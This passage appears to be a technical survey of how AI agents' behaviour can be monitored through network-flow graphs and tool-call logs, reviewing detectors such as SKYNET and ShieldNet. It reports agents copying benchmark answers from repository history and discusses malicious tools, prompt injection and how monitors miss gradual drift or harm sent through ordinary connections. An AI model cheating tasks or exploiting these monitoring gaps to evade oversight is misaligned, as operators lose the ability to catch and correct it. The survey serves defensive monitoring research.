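An agent has to make unusual connections to break into a website. In one session, the agent explored the shop, listed its interfaces and attempted SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a website's input. Encryption hides the commands, but the scanning and repeated requests still show up in the traffic. When an agent writes malicious code, the harm is in the text, which encryption also hides. The agent exchanges text with its model and edits files much as it does when writing any other code. Li and colleagues report that the main differences in traffic are repeated attempts to get around restrictions and the extra model calls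 these involve.

Tik-Tok and three other classifiers that judge whole sessions did pick up those differences, performing relatively well on all three malicious tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that abuse leaves identifiable traces in traffic. That conclusion may be too strong, because they divided the sessions at random within each task. The classifiers therefore trained on labelled examples of all three malicious tasks, which an unsupervised detector would not have. The 3,114 sessions also cover only 659 distinct problems, so many test sessions probably repeat a problem from the training set. A classifier could do well by recognising the traffic patterns of these particular benchmarks without learning anything about harm in general.

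Harm can be hard to detect even when it involves extra connections. In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid attack code inside tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol. One tool correctly reported the time in Kolkata while also querying a network device for its configuration. They trained a small language model on labelled lists of network events. With decrypted web traffic, the model found nearly all of the malicious tools and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. Without decryption, it wrongly flagged 89.6% of the harmless tools, often because it misclassified ordinary encrypted traffic as data theft. The error is understandable because an agent regularly uploads long conversations to its model.

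The good result with decryption may also be inflated. To confirm that each attack had run, Yuan and colleagues made the attack code send a harmless signal, such as a ping. Their printed example of an attack trace includes a ping, so the model may have partly learned to recognise the signal.

### Recognising scenarios and steps

In ANT's second test, the classifiers predicted the scenario of each session. Their accuracy ranged from 0.431 to 0.727, compared with 0.344 for always guessing the most common scenario. They often confused assessing scientific evidence with answering general questions, both of which consist mostly of searching, reading and writing an answer.

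Li and colleagues then retrained the eight whole-session classifiers on parts of the traffic. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points when they used only the exchanges between agent and model, and fell by 4.3 points when they used everything else. So the clearest evidence about the kind of work is in the traffic to the model provider. This is a problem for a flow graph, which usually represents that traffic as a single edge that every session has. The edge's totals may differ between scenarios, but the graph doesn't keep the order and timing of the packets.

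In the third test, naming individual steps, the classifiers' accuracy was only 0.355 to 0.462, compared with 0.25 for always guessing "search". The ten most common of the 47 groups make up 72% of the test steps but over 91% of each classifier's correct answers, so the classifiers mostly fail to recognise rare steps. Once the addresses were masked, they sometimes confused even web searches and web fetches, although the two usually reach different destinations.

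Some of these errors may come from the labels, because the boundaries between groups are partly arbitrary. When Li and colleagues repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the results had an agreement score of about 0.51, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Even so, it would be unwise to reconstruct an agent's steps from traffic alone when a session log could supply them.

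### Identifying the agent

Classifiers can identify which agent is running from its encrypted traffic. AgentPrint, the eavesdropping system in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, cuts the traffic between users and online agents into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and gives the counts to a neural network trained on labelled examples. It identified which of 50 agents a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866, and which of five types of activity the agent was engaged in with an F1 of 0.924. When the test included agents it had not been trained on, the median F1 for identifying the known agents stayed above 0.80.

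Deep Fingerprinting's F1 for malicious sessions in ANT was about the same, 0.872, but this was for a task with only two classes, compared with AgentPrint's 50. Most of ANT's other classifiers did far worse. The datasets differ too much for an exact comparison, but a plausible reason for ANT's weaker results is that an agent's software and model affect every exchange in a session, while a harmful purpose may affect only a few.

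AgentPrint's test was also easier than real use, where people don't always ask an agent to do its main job. The researchers wrote prompts to make each agent use its main function, because an email-writing agent that answers a casual health question produces much the same traffic as any chatbot.

Encrypted traffic can reveal which model an agent uses and what kind of task it is doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times. A classifier that used packet sizes, directions and timing, but no addresses, identified the right model 97.7% of the time and the right category of prompt, out of six, 76.7% of the time. They also recorded teams of two to five agents, all using the same model, on ten kinds of task, and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. The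 task was still detectable from the traffic of one team member.

Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer has labelled examples of every possible answer and knows where each session starts and ends. A company monitoring its own agents could meet both conditions for routine work, but it would have no labelled examples of tasks nobody had anticipated.

Strong fingerprints could help an anomaly detector find an unapproved agent running behind a familiar address. But if switching to a new model changes the traffic this much, a detector trained before the switch could give every session a high score afterwards, even though the agents were doing the same work.

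Websites can also recognise the agents that visit them. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website with buttons, hidden panels and delayed responses, and had six web agents, people and traditional crawlers visit it. A classifier that combined request timing, connection settings, web headers and behaviour on the page told them all apart with 100% accuracy. Claude's and Gemini's network traffic looked almost identical, but the two agents moved the mouse and pressed keys differently.

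Similarly, Wang (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguish seven browsing agents from people and from one another. Cloudflare's commercial bot detector recognised only one of the seven. Flow records don't contain these behavioural signals, but the example company could collect them on its own accounting site, where they might show that an agent was using an employee's account.

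Fingerprinting also makes the privacy problem worse. AgentPrint combines the agents a person uses over time to guess which of 12 occupation categories they belong to. In a test with 49 real users, the correct category was among its top three guesses 69% of the time.

### What destinations add

Li and colleagues masked addresses so that a classifier couldn't learn that traffic to the practice web shop is always malicious, a rule that would be useless anywhere else. But a flow graph is built from destinations, so ANT's results provide little evidence of how much a graph could reveal.

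Other work suggests that the sites an agent visits reveal a lot about its subject matter. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard et al., 2025) describes an attack that tries to reconstruct prompts from the addresses that web-research agents visit and the times of the visits. The agents contacted 70 to 140 domains, and the attack recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in the prompts, by the researchers' own measure. An operator who knew the topic of a research session could use the same information to notice that the agent had strayed from it, but an agent can also do harm while staying on topic.

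Destinations also help to interpret behaviour. Canale and Soulis found that rules that ignored destinations mistook other programs for agents. Destinations probably help to identify harm too, because uploading a file to the company's document store and uploading it to a stranger's server can produce nearly identical packets.

However, many sessions involve very few destinations. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, recorded the commands, files and hosts that a coding agent used on 77 tasks, with three runs of each. With one of the models they tested, the agent used a host other than the model provider on only 31 tasks. For the other 46, a graph of outside connections would have had a single edge.

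Bühler and colleagues represent each run as a star-shaped graph, with the agent in the center and the commands, files and hosts around it, and measure how similar the graphs are. In 92.2% of comparisons across three models, repeated runs of one task were more similar to each other than sets of runs that included a very different task. Files and commands contributed much of this difference. The method uses no attack labels and its graphs include destinations, but it compares runs rather than scoring anomalies.

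In one example, an agent checked the same list of references for fabricated entries three times and reached the right answer each time. All three runs contacted three scholarly databases, and the third also tried Bing, DuckDuckGo and another database after its first lookups gave unclear results. A detector trained on the first two runs could reasonably flag the third, but an analyst who investigated would find only that the agent had tried a web search.

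### The missing test

Searches of recent preprints in December 2026 found no study that tests an unsupervised flow-graph detector on agent traffic. The searches did not cover companies' own reports or the news, so an unpublished or commercial test may exist. ANT has the most relevant data, but all 13 of its classifiers need labels. TFusion is a partial exception because it learns to represent flows from harmless traffic alone. It then needs labelled attacks to decide which sessions are malicious, and it still missed 14 of the 20.

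The studies that score agents without attack labels use other kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues train only on harmless sessions, but they score tool-call graphs. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) ran an existing detector of regular, repeated connections on simulated agent traffic. The detector gave everything a score of zero, including the simulated attacks, so the test is largely inconclusive.

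The most informative substitute is a test on records from the agent's own machine. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that corrupt an agent's memory, instructions or settings. They trained detectors on harmless runs and tested them on runs from different scenarios. STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system, caught all 55 attacks but also flagged 58 of 60 harmless runs. UNICORN, which models graphs of processes and files, flagged 35 of the 41 attacks it could analyse and 35 of 47 harmless runs.

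Those false-positive rates, 97% and 74%, would make either detector useless as an alarm. Network flows are much coarser than operating-system records, so a flow-graph detector might be less sensitive to small variations in how an agent works, but it might also miss more attacks. Still, the results show that a detector can fit harmless agent runs and then flag most new harmless runs as anomalous.

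Existing recordings could support a first test of flow graphs if the published captures still contain the destinations. ANT has 2,698 harmless sessions. Researchers could train a detector on the sessions from most of the harmless tasks, then score the three malicious tasks alongside several harmless ones left out of training. If the unfamiliar harmless tasks scored as high as the malicious ones, the detector would mostly be measuring novelty. The practice web shop would need an address that looks like any other site's, or the detector could identify the break-ins by address alone.

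## Scoring the graph of tool calls

Several researchers have built graph-based detectors for agents' own logs, which can include what an agent asked each tool to do and what the tool returned. There is no test on flow graphs, so these studies are the closest evidence on whether a detector can learn normal agent work and whether a graph helps.

### From a session log to a graph

A tool-call graph links an agent's steps by their order, by delegation (one agent handing part of a task to another) and by the data passed between them. Each node can include details such as the tool's name, arguments and response.

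Suppose the invoice agent reads a bill, looks up the supplier in the register, checks the purchase order and schedules a payment. The order edges form a chain of four calls. The data edges show where each call got its information, and the bank account number in the payment should come from the register. If a fraudulent bill leads the agent to pay the account printed on it, the data edge for the account number starts at the bill instead. The agent still contacts its usual destinations in the usual order and sends about as much data, so the flow graph looks normal.

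The tool-call log also covers file edits, local tools and search queries, which flow records do not show. But it may omit connections that a shell command opens or what a scheduled script does later, and an agent or intruder with enough access could alter it.

Logs record the order of calls but rarely record which earlier result a call relied on, so order edges are more reliable than data edges. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, infers data edges from matching text. Two calls are linked if the later call's arguments contain the first 50 characters of the earlier response, or any of its first five words that is at least five characters long. The rule skips responses of more than 1,000 characters, so it would probably miss an account number at the bottom of a long bill. Delegation edges can also be missing. Wang and colleagues found that logging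 systems capture interactions between agents less consistently than individual calls.

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) proposes grading each data edge as observed in the log, declared by extra logging, or inferred from an assumption. The crudest assumption is that every step used every earlier step. A session of n steps then always has n(n − 1)/2 data edges (190 for 20 steps), so the edges add no information beyond the number of steps.

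### Tool names and text

Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 agent tasks, such as managing files, alarms and calendars. It includes 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacker changed both the arguments sent to a tool and the tool's response in 82% of the attacks, and only one of them in the rest.

Zavrak trained classifiers on labelled sessions, so the results show which parts of a log are informative but don't test anomaly detection. One set of inputs was metadata, consisting of the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments that reveals little about their meaning. The other set was text embeddings of each call's arguments and response, produced by a small language model. The table gives the AUROC on tasks absent from training.

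| Classifier | Input | Uses the graph | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GraphSAGE | metadata | yes | 0.640 |
| GraphSAGE | text | yes | 0.917 |
| Simple neural network | text | no | 0.896 |
| Logistic regression | text | no | 0.917 |
| XGBoost | text | no | 0.975 |

XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, beat every graph network by a clear margin, even though it received only the average and maximum of each session's text embeddings. Switching from metadata to text raised GraphSAGE's AUROC by 0.277, while using the graph gave GraphSAGE an advantage of only 0.021 over the simple neural network.

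The choice of attacks favours detectors that use text. If an attacker only swaps an argument, such as a file path, the text changes but the tools and their order may not, so a flow detector would probably have little evidence of the attack. Attacks that add calls, for example to read a password file and email it to a stranger, might leave a clearer trace in the metadata or the structure. Text isn't always enough either. In one run, GraphSAGE caught 87% of the sessions in which both arguments and responses had changed, but only 37% of the 57 in which only the arguments had.

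Zavrak also showed that the way sessions are split can easily inflate a detector's score. The results above come from a task-disjoint split, which puts all sessions of a given task in either the training data or the test data. When Zavrak split the sessions at random instead, the AUROC from metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with GAT, another graph network. With text, the AUROC rose from 0.891 to 0.992. A random split lets a classifier memorise tasks. If most training sessions for one calendar task were attacked, the classifier can learn that task's usual tools and predict "attacked" whenever they reappear. ANT's random split may have inflated its classifiers' scores in the same way.

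Even the task-disjoint results may be too high, because all the attacked sessions came from one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal ones came from eight. A classifier that reads text could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak found no sign that metadata revealed which model was used, but could not rule this out for text.

Zavrak found that training a graph network only on normal sessions, before training it with labels, did not help. With all the labels, the network's AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.944 for one trained on labels from the start. With a tenth of the labels, the AUROCs were 0.686 and 0.800. This is discouraging for training only on normal sessions, although Zavrak did not test a detector that directly scores departures from them.

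### Many kinds of normal session

Zhang and colleagues built SKYNET, a detector that does score such departures and trains only on normal sessions. Its graph also has edges for messages between agents.

During training, SKYNET makes altered copies of each session. Some changes are harmless, such as reordering two independent steps or hiding a nonessential note. Others break one of four rules: agents keep to their roles, data comes from expected sources, handovers are completed, and the work does not loop endlessly. Redirecting the account number in the invoice example would break the rule about data sources. One graph network computes an embedding h from the attributes of the steps, and another computes t from the shape of the graph. Training moves each session's embeddings closer to those of its harmless copy and further from those of the rule-breaking copies and other sessions.

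Anomal-E shuffles flow features without using any knowledge of how agents go wrong. SKYNET's altered copies are more relevant to agents, but they reflect its designers' expectations, so training on them probably helps less with an anomaly that breaks none of the four rules.

After training, SKYNET joins the two embeddings and groups the normal sessions into 150 clusters, which Zhang and colleagues call modes. A new session's score is its squared distance from the centre c of the nearest mode:

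```
z = [h, √1.2 · t]
score = smallest value of ‖z − c‖² over the 150 modes
```

An example with two-number embeddings shows why the number of modes matters. Suppose normal sessions form two equally large clusters, centred at (1, 1) and (5, 1). With one mode per cluster, an ordinary session at (4.8, 1.1) scores 0.05 and an odd session at (3, 1) scores 4. With only one mode, the centre would be at (3, 1), so the ordinary session would score 3.25 and the odd one zero.

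Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using the scores of normal training sessions, aiming for a false-positive rate below 1%. They tested SKYNET on three collections of sessions in which agents had failed or done something unsafe, and compared it with other detectors, including the graph-based GUARDIAN.

| Source of sessions | Sessions | SKYNET flagged | GUARDIAN flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe behaviour) | 111 | 100% | 100% |
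| AgentErrorBench (ordinary failures) | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| ATBench (attacks and failures) | 497 | 82.7% | 18.3% |
| Normal test sessions | 562 | 0.89% | 0.18% |

SKYNET wrongly flagged five of 562 sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.89%, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.4% to 2%. In the first section's example, where 20 of 10,000 sessions were harmful, SKYNET's false-positive rate and its recall on ATBench would give about 17 correct alerts and 89 false ones, so about one alert in six would be correct.

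On ATBench, SKYNET caught all 25 sessions in which a tool did something malicious. It caught 74% of sessions with indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and 76% of those in which the agent itself failed. Zhang and colleagues say these sessions most closely resemble normal ones.

Of the changes tested, using a single mode reduced performance the most. In a separate run on all three collections together, it cut recall from 94.8% to 65.6% and left the false-positive rate unchanged. An operator whose agents do several kinds of work should therefore avoid fitting one average profile to all of it, although even many modes may not cover an agent with open-ended tasks.

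The evidence that the graph's structure improves detection is weaker. Removing the network that processes this structure reduced SKYNET's recall from 94.8% to 90.6%, but the full detector's recall on the same data was only 89.4% in the main experiment. The 5.4-point difference between the two runs of the full detector is larger than the 4.2-point drop from removing the network.

SKYNET is fast enough for early warning. On average, it took 0.08 seconds to score a finished session and about 0.1 seconds or less to update the score after a new step. Zhang and colleagues measured the speed of these updates but not how many anomalies they would reveal before a session ended.

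### Recognising the source

The main weakness of the SKYNET test is that its normal and anomalous sessions come from different sources. The normal ones come from ETO, a collection in which agents do household chores in a text game, run simulated science experiments and shop on a mock website. A detector could score well by flagging everything that did not look like ETO, including harmless sessions with unfamiliar tools.

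For the rival graph detectors, Zhang and colleagues removed raw text and adjusted for graph size, but they left in tool names and action types, which could also identify the source.

SKYNET caught every session in all 17 of AgentErrorBench's categories, including hallucinations, inefficient plans and a category labelled "unknown". It would be surprising if every hallucination changed the graph of steps, so there is some reason to suspect that SKYNET is detecting where the sessions came from rather than their errors. Some of those sessions use the same household and shopping tasks as ETO, so unfamiliar tasks can't be the whole explanation, but differences in the agents or in how researchers recorded the sessions could still reveal the source.

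ATBench allows a rough comparison, because it also contains about 500 safe sessions. Zavrak trained classifiers on safe and unsafe ATBench sessions, using labels and full text, and the best had an AUROC of only 0.784. It caught 61% of the unsafe sessions and wrongly flagged 21% of the safe ones. SKYNET appears to do far better without labels. It may be the better method, and Zavrak had only about 700 training sessions, but much of the gap is probably because Zavrak's safe sessions came from the same source as the unsafe ones. Running SKYNET on ATBench's safe sessions would help test this. If it flagged most of those too, it would mainly be detecting which source a session came from.

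### When structure beats simple features

*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking normal and anomalous steps from the same sessions. Teams of agents solve puzzles in simulated escape rooms, and a program with the answers labels every action as right or wrong. The anomalies are therefore mistakes, not attacks. The test data for detectors comes from 17,180 actions, about 20% of them wrong.

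Ma and colleagues compared 25 detectors. Among those trained only on correct actions, DOMINANT, which reconstructs a graph of the agents and their messages, had the highest AUROC, at 0.702. A one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM), which draws a boundary around normal data, reached 0.600 with plain features such as response times, token counts and text embeddings. Two other detectors that use the graph, TAM and BlindGuard, scored 0.423 and 0.415, worse than guessing. When trained with labels, XGBoost reached 0.878 on plain features, compared with 0.834 for the best graph method.

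When Ma and colleagues scored each of the seven types of action separately, DOMINANT lost its lead over OC-SVM. Its average AUROC fell to 0.45, while OC-SVM's was 0.61. The agents got the final calculation wrong 43% of the time but almost never misjudged whether a puzzle was solved. A detector could therefore get a respectable overall AUROC by giving every calculation a high anomaly score, even if it couldn't tell good calculations from bad ones, and DOMINANT seems to have done something similar.

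In MAADBENCH puzzles with several mistakes, the detectors usually missed the first one. Their average recall was 29% for the first mistake and 47% for those in the middle. These figures may be too high, because Ma and colleagues split the actions at random, which can put actions from one session in both training and test data.

GRADE tests more directly whether the edges matter. Zhao tried to predict which agent sessions in six collections would fail at their task. The baseline used the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Adding four summaries of the data edges, such as the length of the longest chain, raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.14 on three collections and did not help on the other three. One of the three that improved was a collection of coding sessions, where the gain of 0.085 became a loss of 0.011 when Zhao kept tasks apart.

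Zhao also built fake graphs, in which each step relied on the same number of earlier steps as before, but on different ones. If the real connections were informative, the real graphs should have predicted failure better. In every collection, the two AUROCs were within about 0.01 of each other, and Zhao's statistical test found no significant difference. On another set of coding sessions, linking each step to the one before it gave an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.804 for the real edges. The comparison with fake graphs is limited because rewiring cannot change two of the four summaries, and a graph network did perform better with the real edges than with a cruder fake. Still, a graph can improve predictions without its particular connections being the reason.

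In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a profile of normal behavior to find where a failed session went wrong, so that the agent can try again. Their graph links an agent's steps by order and by shared data or errors. They trained a graph network to fill in hidden parts of 21,143 successful sessions, mostly programming and command-line work. The network gives high scores to steps whose surroundings it predicts badly. They tested it on customer-service tasks, which were not in its training data.

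In 56 of 78 failed sessions at a simulated bank, the parts flagged by this network and a simpler detector included the earliest wrong step, though that number depends on how much of each session they flagged. The highest-scoring step was a median of 5.5 steps from the earliest wrong one, barely better than the 6.0 for a rule that looks only at how recent a step is. Yet AgentTether repaired 69% of failed sessions with the network and 46% without it.

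This is a hopeful sign that a profile learned from one kind of work can be useful for another. But Zhao and colleagues applied AgentTether only to sessions already known to have failed, so the test gives no false-positive rate. Removing the network also removed everything it had learned about normal work, so the drop in repairs doesn't show how much the graph itself contributed.

Structure should help most when an attack changes the connections between steps but each step still looks ordinary, as when the account number comes from the wrong source. None of these studies tests such cases separately. The example company should therefore start with counts and text features, compared among sessions of the same kind. It should add data edges only if they catch more staged incidents than rewired edges do on tasks new to the detector.

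### Matching logged calls to flows

The company could also check its logs and flow records against each other. A logged call that uses the network should usually have a matching flow, and most flows should have a logged call that explains them. This proposal is an untested inference from how the two kinds of record work. Wang and colleagues name only two logging systems that combine records from inside the agent's software with records from outside it. They point out that outside records usually lack context about the agent, so someone has to work out which of the agent's actions each record belongs to.

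The following invented invoice session leaves out the model calls.

| Time | Logged call | Recorded flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | read bill | mail server, 450 KB received | match |
| 10:02:19 | look up supplier | supplier register, 10 KB received | match |
| 10:02:24 | check purchase order | accounting system, 15 KB received | match |
| 10:02:31 | convert bill to text (local tool) | none | match, no flow expected |
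| 10:02:33 | none | unknown server, 470 KB sent | unexplained flow |
| 10:02:40 | save bill | document store, 455 KB sent | match |

The log alone looks normal, but an analyst who also has the flow records can guess that the conversion tool sent a copy of the bill to someone else. Yuan and colleagues hid an attack in a time-telling tool. That tool would leave the same kind of mismatch between the log and the flow records if the company recorded the tool server's traffic.

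The company would need a rule for each tool. A web fetch should match a flow to the named site, and a local file edit should match none. Calls to a remote tool server can share a connection, so the rule should require that a connection to that server was open at the time, not that each call has its own flow. Comparing sizes is a useful second check, because a call with a two-line argument shouldn't coincide with a 5 MB upload. Shell commands are the hardest to handle. The company could list the destinations it expects for common commands, such as the package registry for a software installation, and treat other flows during a command as unexplained.

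Many mismatches would be innocent. A flow may have no matching call because the agent's software checked for updates or a scheduled script ran after its session had ended. A call without a flow could mean that the tool used a stored copy of a page, that the connection failed before anything was recorded, or that the traffic took a route the company does not monitor. It could also mean that the log entry is false. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot tamper with SKYNET's records, and the company could test that assumption using flow records collected outside the agent's machine.

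Matching would probably help most with the research agent, which routinely contacts new sites. Each new site should correspond to a fetch in the log, and one that doesn't is suspicious. Because the check compares a session's traffic with that session's own log, it needs no stable profile of the agent's work and applies even if the agent has never done two similar tasks.

Matching calls to flows would miss harm that the agent does through ordinary logged calls. If the agent uploads a contract to a stranger's server with its usual upload tool, the call and the flow match. A secret sent in a search query would also pass. The company would need an egress rule or a content monitor to catch either.

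Before relying on the check, the company would need to know how many unexplained flows a normal session has. Researchers could make a first estimate from the ANT recordings if the published files still contain the destinations. If normal sessions have few unexplained flows, the count could serve as an anomaly score without any graph network.

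## Why normal behaviour is hard to define for open-ended agents

Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) asked why few organisations used machine-learning anomaly detectors on their networks, even though researchers had published many. It argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary traffic and treats everything else as suspect. That makes sense only in a "closed world", where the training data cover everything normal.

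Sommer and Paxson also noted that even basic traffic measures, such as the amount of data or the length of connections, can vary widely within hours at a single site. Detection errors also do more harm than a bookshop's bad recommendation, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed intrusion can do serious damage. They also described a "semantic gap" between unusual and harmful activity.

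*MCPShield* (2026), a defence for agents that use Model Context Protocol servers, uses a language model to compare a server's recent behaviour with an earlier baseline. The model's instructions state that changes alone are not malicious, and that new domains or a different number of tools can be benign. They call for a high score only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. A flow-graph detector could pick up a new domain, but it has no tool description to check the behaviour against.

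All of this is harder with an open-ended agent, because whoever writes the next prompt can change what is normal.

### Traffic depends on the task

The table shows how much an agent's traffic varies with the kind of work. It gives averages per session, calculated from the totals that Li and colleagues published for ANT.

| Kind of session | Sessions | Flows per session | MB per session |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
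| Computing work | 516 | 40 | 65 |
| Assessing scientific evidence | 853 | 50 | 10 |
| Answering general questions | 1,014 | 88 | 16 |
| Operating applications | 315 | 219 | 47 |
| Misuse | 416 | 132 | 74 |

The harmless sessions average 82 flows, fewer than the malicious ones. But a detector that flagged every session with more than 130 flows would probably flag many sessions in which an agent was only operating applications. Data volume isn't a much better signal, since the malicious sessions transfer about as much data as ordinary computing work.

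For an agent that should be fixing code, 132 flows is more than three times the average. For one that should be operating a web shop, it is well below average. A useful score would therefore measure how likely the traffic is given the agent's task, role and model version, or p(traffic | task, role, version). A detector trained on all sessions together estimates p(traffic), which averages over every kind of work in the training data:

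```
p(traffic) = sum over all contexts c of  p(c) · p(traffic | c)
```

A context c is one combination of task, role and model version, and p(c) is how often it occurs. Suppose 90% of a company's sessions are coding and 10% operate applications, and that 1% of the coding sessions and 60% of the others have more than 200 flows. Over all sessions, the probability of more than 200 flows is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9%, so a detector that doesn't take the task into account gives any such session a surprise of 2.7. A detector that does would give it a surprise of 4.6 if the session was for coding and 0.5 if the agent was operating applications.

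The overall profile also changes whenever the mix of work changes. If half of the sessions operated applications, the probability of more than 200 flows would rise to 30.5%, even though neither kind of session had changed.

Some of this variation comes from the task rather than the model. Pouryousef and colleagues ran all their agent teams on one small model, and the kind of task still affected the number of coordination rounds, the size of requests to the model and the amount of tool activity between them.

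Knowing an agent's task removes only part of the variation in its behaviour. Li and colleagues analysed how the mix of steps, such as searching or writing code, differed between sessions with the same agent software and model. The broad scenario accounted for 35% of the variation and the particular task for another 23%. The remaining 42% was between sessions of the same task, because such sessions often involve different questions or bugs. The analysis used step labels from session logs, so the shares for network traffic may differ.

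An agent's behaviour can vary even when it gets the same prompt. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave 19 tasks to six models ten times each. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same request, so only the model could cause differences. To compare the order of tools in two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence and subtracted the result from 1. The average similarity was 0.87, where two four-call runs that differ in one call would score 0.75. The arguments of the calls, such as search terms and dates, were less stable, with an average overlap of 0.69.

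Vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered these averages to 0.79 and 0.52. Live websites and databases would add further variation. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports similar instability. Four models repeatedly answered the same questions, and each averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question.

Unstable tool arguments matter most for flow graphs, because the argument of a web fetch is the site's address. Two runs can use the same tools in the same order and still contact different destinations.

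### New destinations in ordinary work

The next table shows one invented eight-hour day at the example company. The research agent makes 40 first visits an hour, the same rate as in the earlier scoring example.

| Agent | Destinations that day | Never contacted before | Share new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invoice | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Coding | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| Research | 400 | 320 | 80% |

By comparison, only 15% of the links in the 25-day Los Alamos test period were new.

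A rule that flagged every new destination would raise no alerts for the invoice agent, two for the coding agent and 320 for the research agent. A longer training period would help with the coding agent, which uses a limited number of documentation sites. It would help much less with the research agent, because new questions often lead it to sites that earlier questions did not.

A single profile for all three agents would be even worse. Of their 423 links to destinations that day, 322 (76.1%) are new. If the invoice agent contacted an unknown server, that share would rise only to 76.2%, whereas in the invoice agent's own profile it would rise from zero to one in seven.

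The research agent's profile can still include its rate of new sites. If the agent visited 3,000 new sites in one day, someone should find out why. But the rate also depends on how many questions the sales team asks, and it cannot reveal one bad site among the usual 320.

### Changes of model, prompt or tool

A model update can suddenly change how an agent behaves. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) notes that the new model calls tools less often than its predecessor, reasons more, and starts fewer subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task). The example company's coding agent could therefore make fewer connections to documentation sites, and its traffic to the model provider could change. A detector trained on the old model's traffic might give every new session a high anomaly score.

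An agent's normal traffic also depends on its settings. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model can gather more context than a routine task needs if its effort setting is high. If that context comes from websites or internal servers, raising the setting adds connections to every session. The setting can also change without the operator choosing to change it. When Opus 4.7 was released, Claude Code automatically moved users who had never chosen an effort level to a new one.

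An agent's traffic can change even if the quality of its work doesn't. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says existing prompts should perform well without changes, but it also lists differences from the previous version in how the model groups tool calls, when it searches and how it uses subagents. Any of these differences could alter a flow graph.

An upgrade can also remove a tool. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes Claude Opus 5 as a drop-in upgrade for Opus 4.8 but states that web fetch is not available on it. An operator whose agent relied on that tool would have to replace it, perhaps with a program on the company's own network. Dozens of websites could then appear as new nodes in the graph.

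The software around the model changes even more often. Anthropic's *Week 27* (2026) covers Claude Code releases 2.1.195 to 2.1.201, all from one week. Many subscribers got a new default model, and subagents began to run in the background by default. Some background agents began to upload finished code and open a draft proposal to merge it, instead of stopping to ask. That upload could add a connection to the code repository at the end of sessions that previously made none.

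Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems for *Measuring Agents in Production* and found that some kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break an agent's workflow.

### Misbehaviour in the training data

Benign-only training assumes that someone can recognise and remove the bad sessions. Zhang and colleagues assume that an operator has a representative, though not exhaustive, collection of harmless sessions.

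With agents, even a reviewer who reads every action can miss misbehaviour. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a coding benchmark on which some agents copied the correct answer from the repository's history instead of solving the problem. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the action as non-suspicious. The mistake is understandable, because programmers often look through a repository's history. The researchers also built a tool that groups similar actions so that a person can inspect unusual ones. It helped them find the same weakness in another benchmark, Commit0, where the weakness had inflated the scores of five models.

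The cheating was local, so a flow graph would not have shown it. But an operator who trained any detector on those sessions would include the cheating in its profile of normal behaviour.

Some detectors tolerate a few bad examples in their training data, as Anomal-E did on one dataset. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite a method that trains by filling in hidden parts of flow sequences and works better on contaminated data, raising AUROC by more than 0.09 on some datasets. These results are reassuring if the bad traffic is rare and scattered.

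A detector that learns normal behaviour from an agent's past sessions may miss a harmful connection that was present from the start. For example, an invoice agent's document converter might have sent a copy of every bill to an outside server since the day the company installed it. The detector would treat that server as one of the agent's usual destinations because every session connects to it. If the supplier later fixed the converter, the first clean session would lack that edge, and the detector might flag that session instead.

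A detector that is continually retrained can gradually come to treat misbehaviour as normal. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) describes a simulated agent that follows every rule while its habits change. In one scenario, the share of borderline tools among the agent's choices rises from 20% to 75%. One detector in the comparison uses the last 30 steps as its baseline. If the change takes 250 steps, the share rises by 0.22 percentage points a step, so this baseline is only about three points behind the agent's current behaviour. Random variation over 30 steps is typically seven points or more, enough to hide the difference. A baseline fixed at the start would eventually differ from the agent's behaviour by 55 points.

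### Harm through familiar connections

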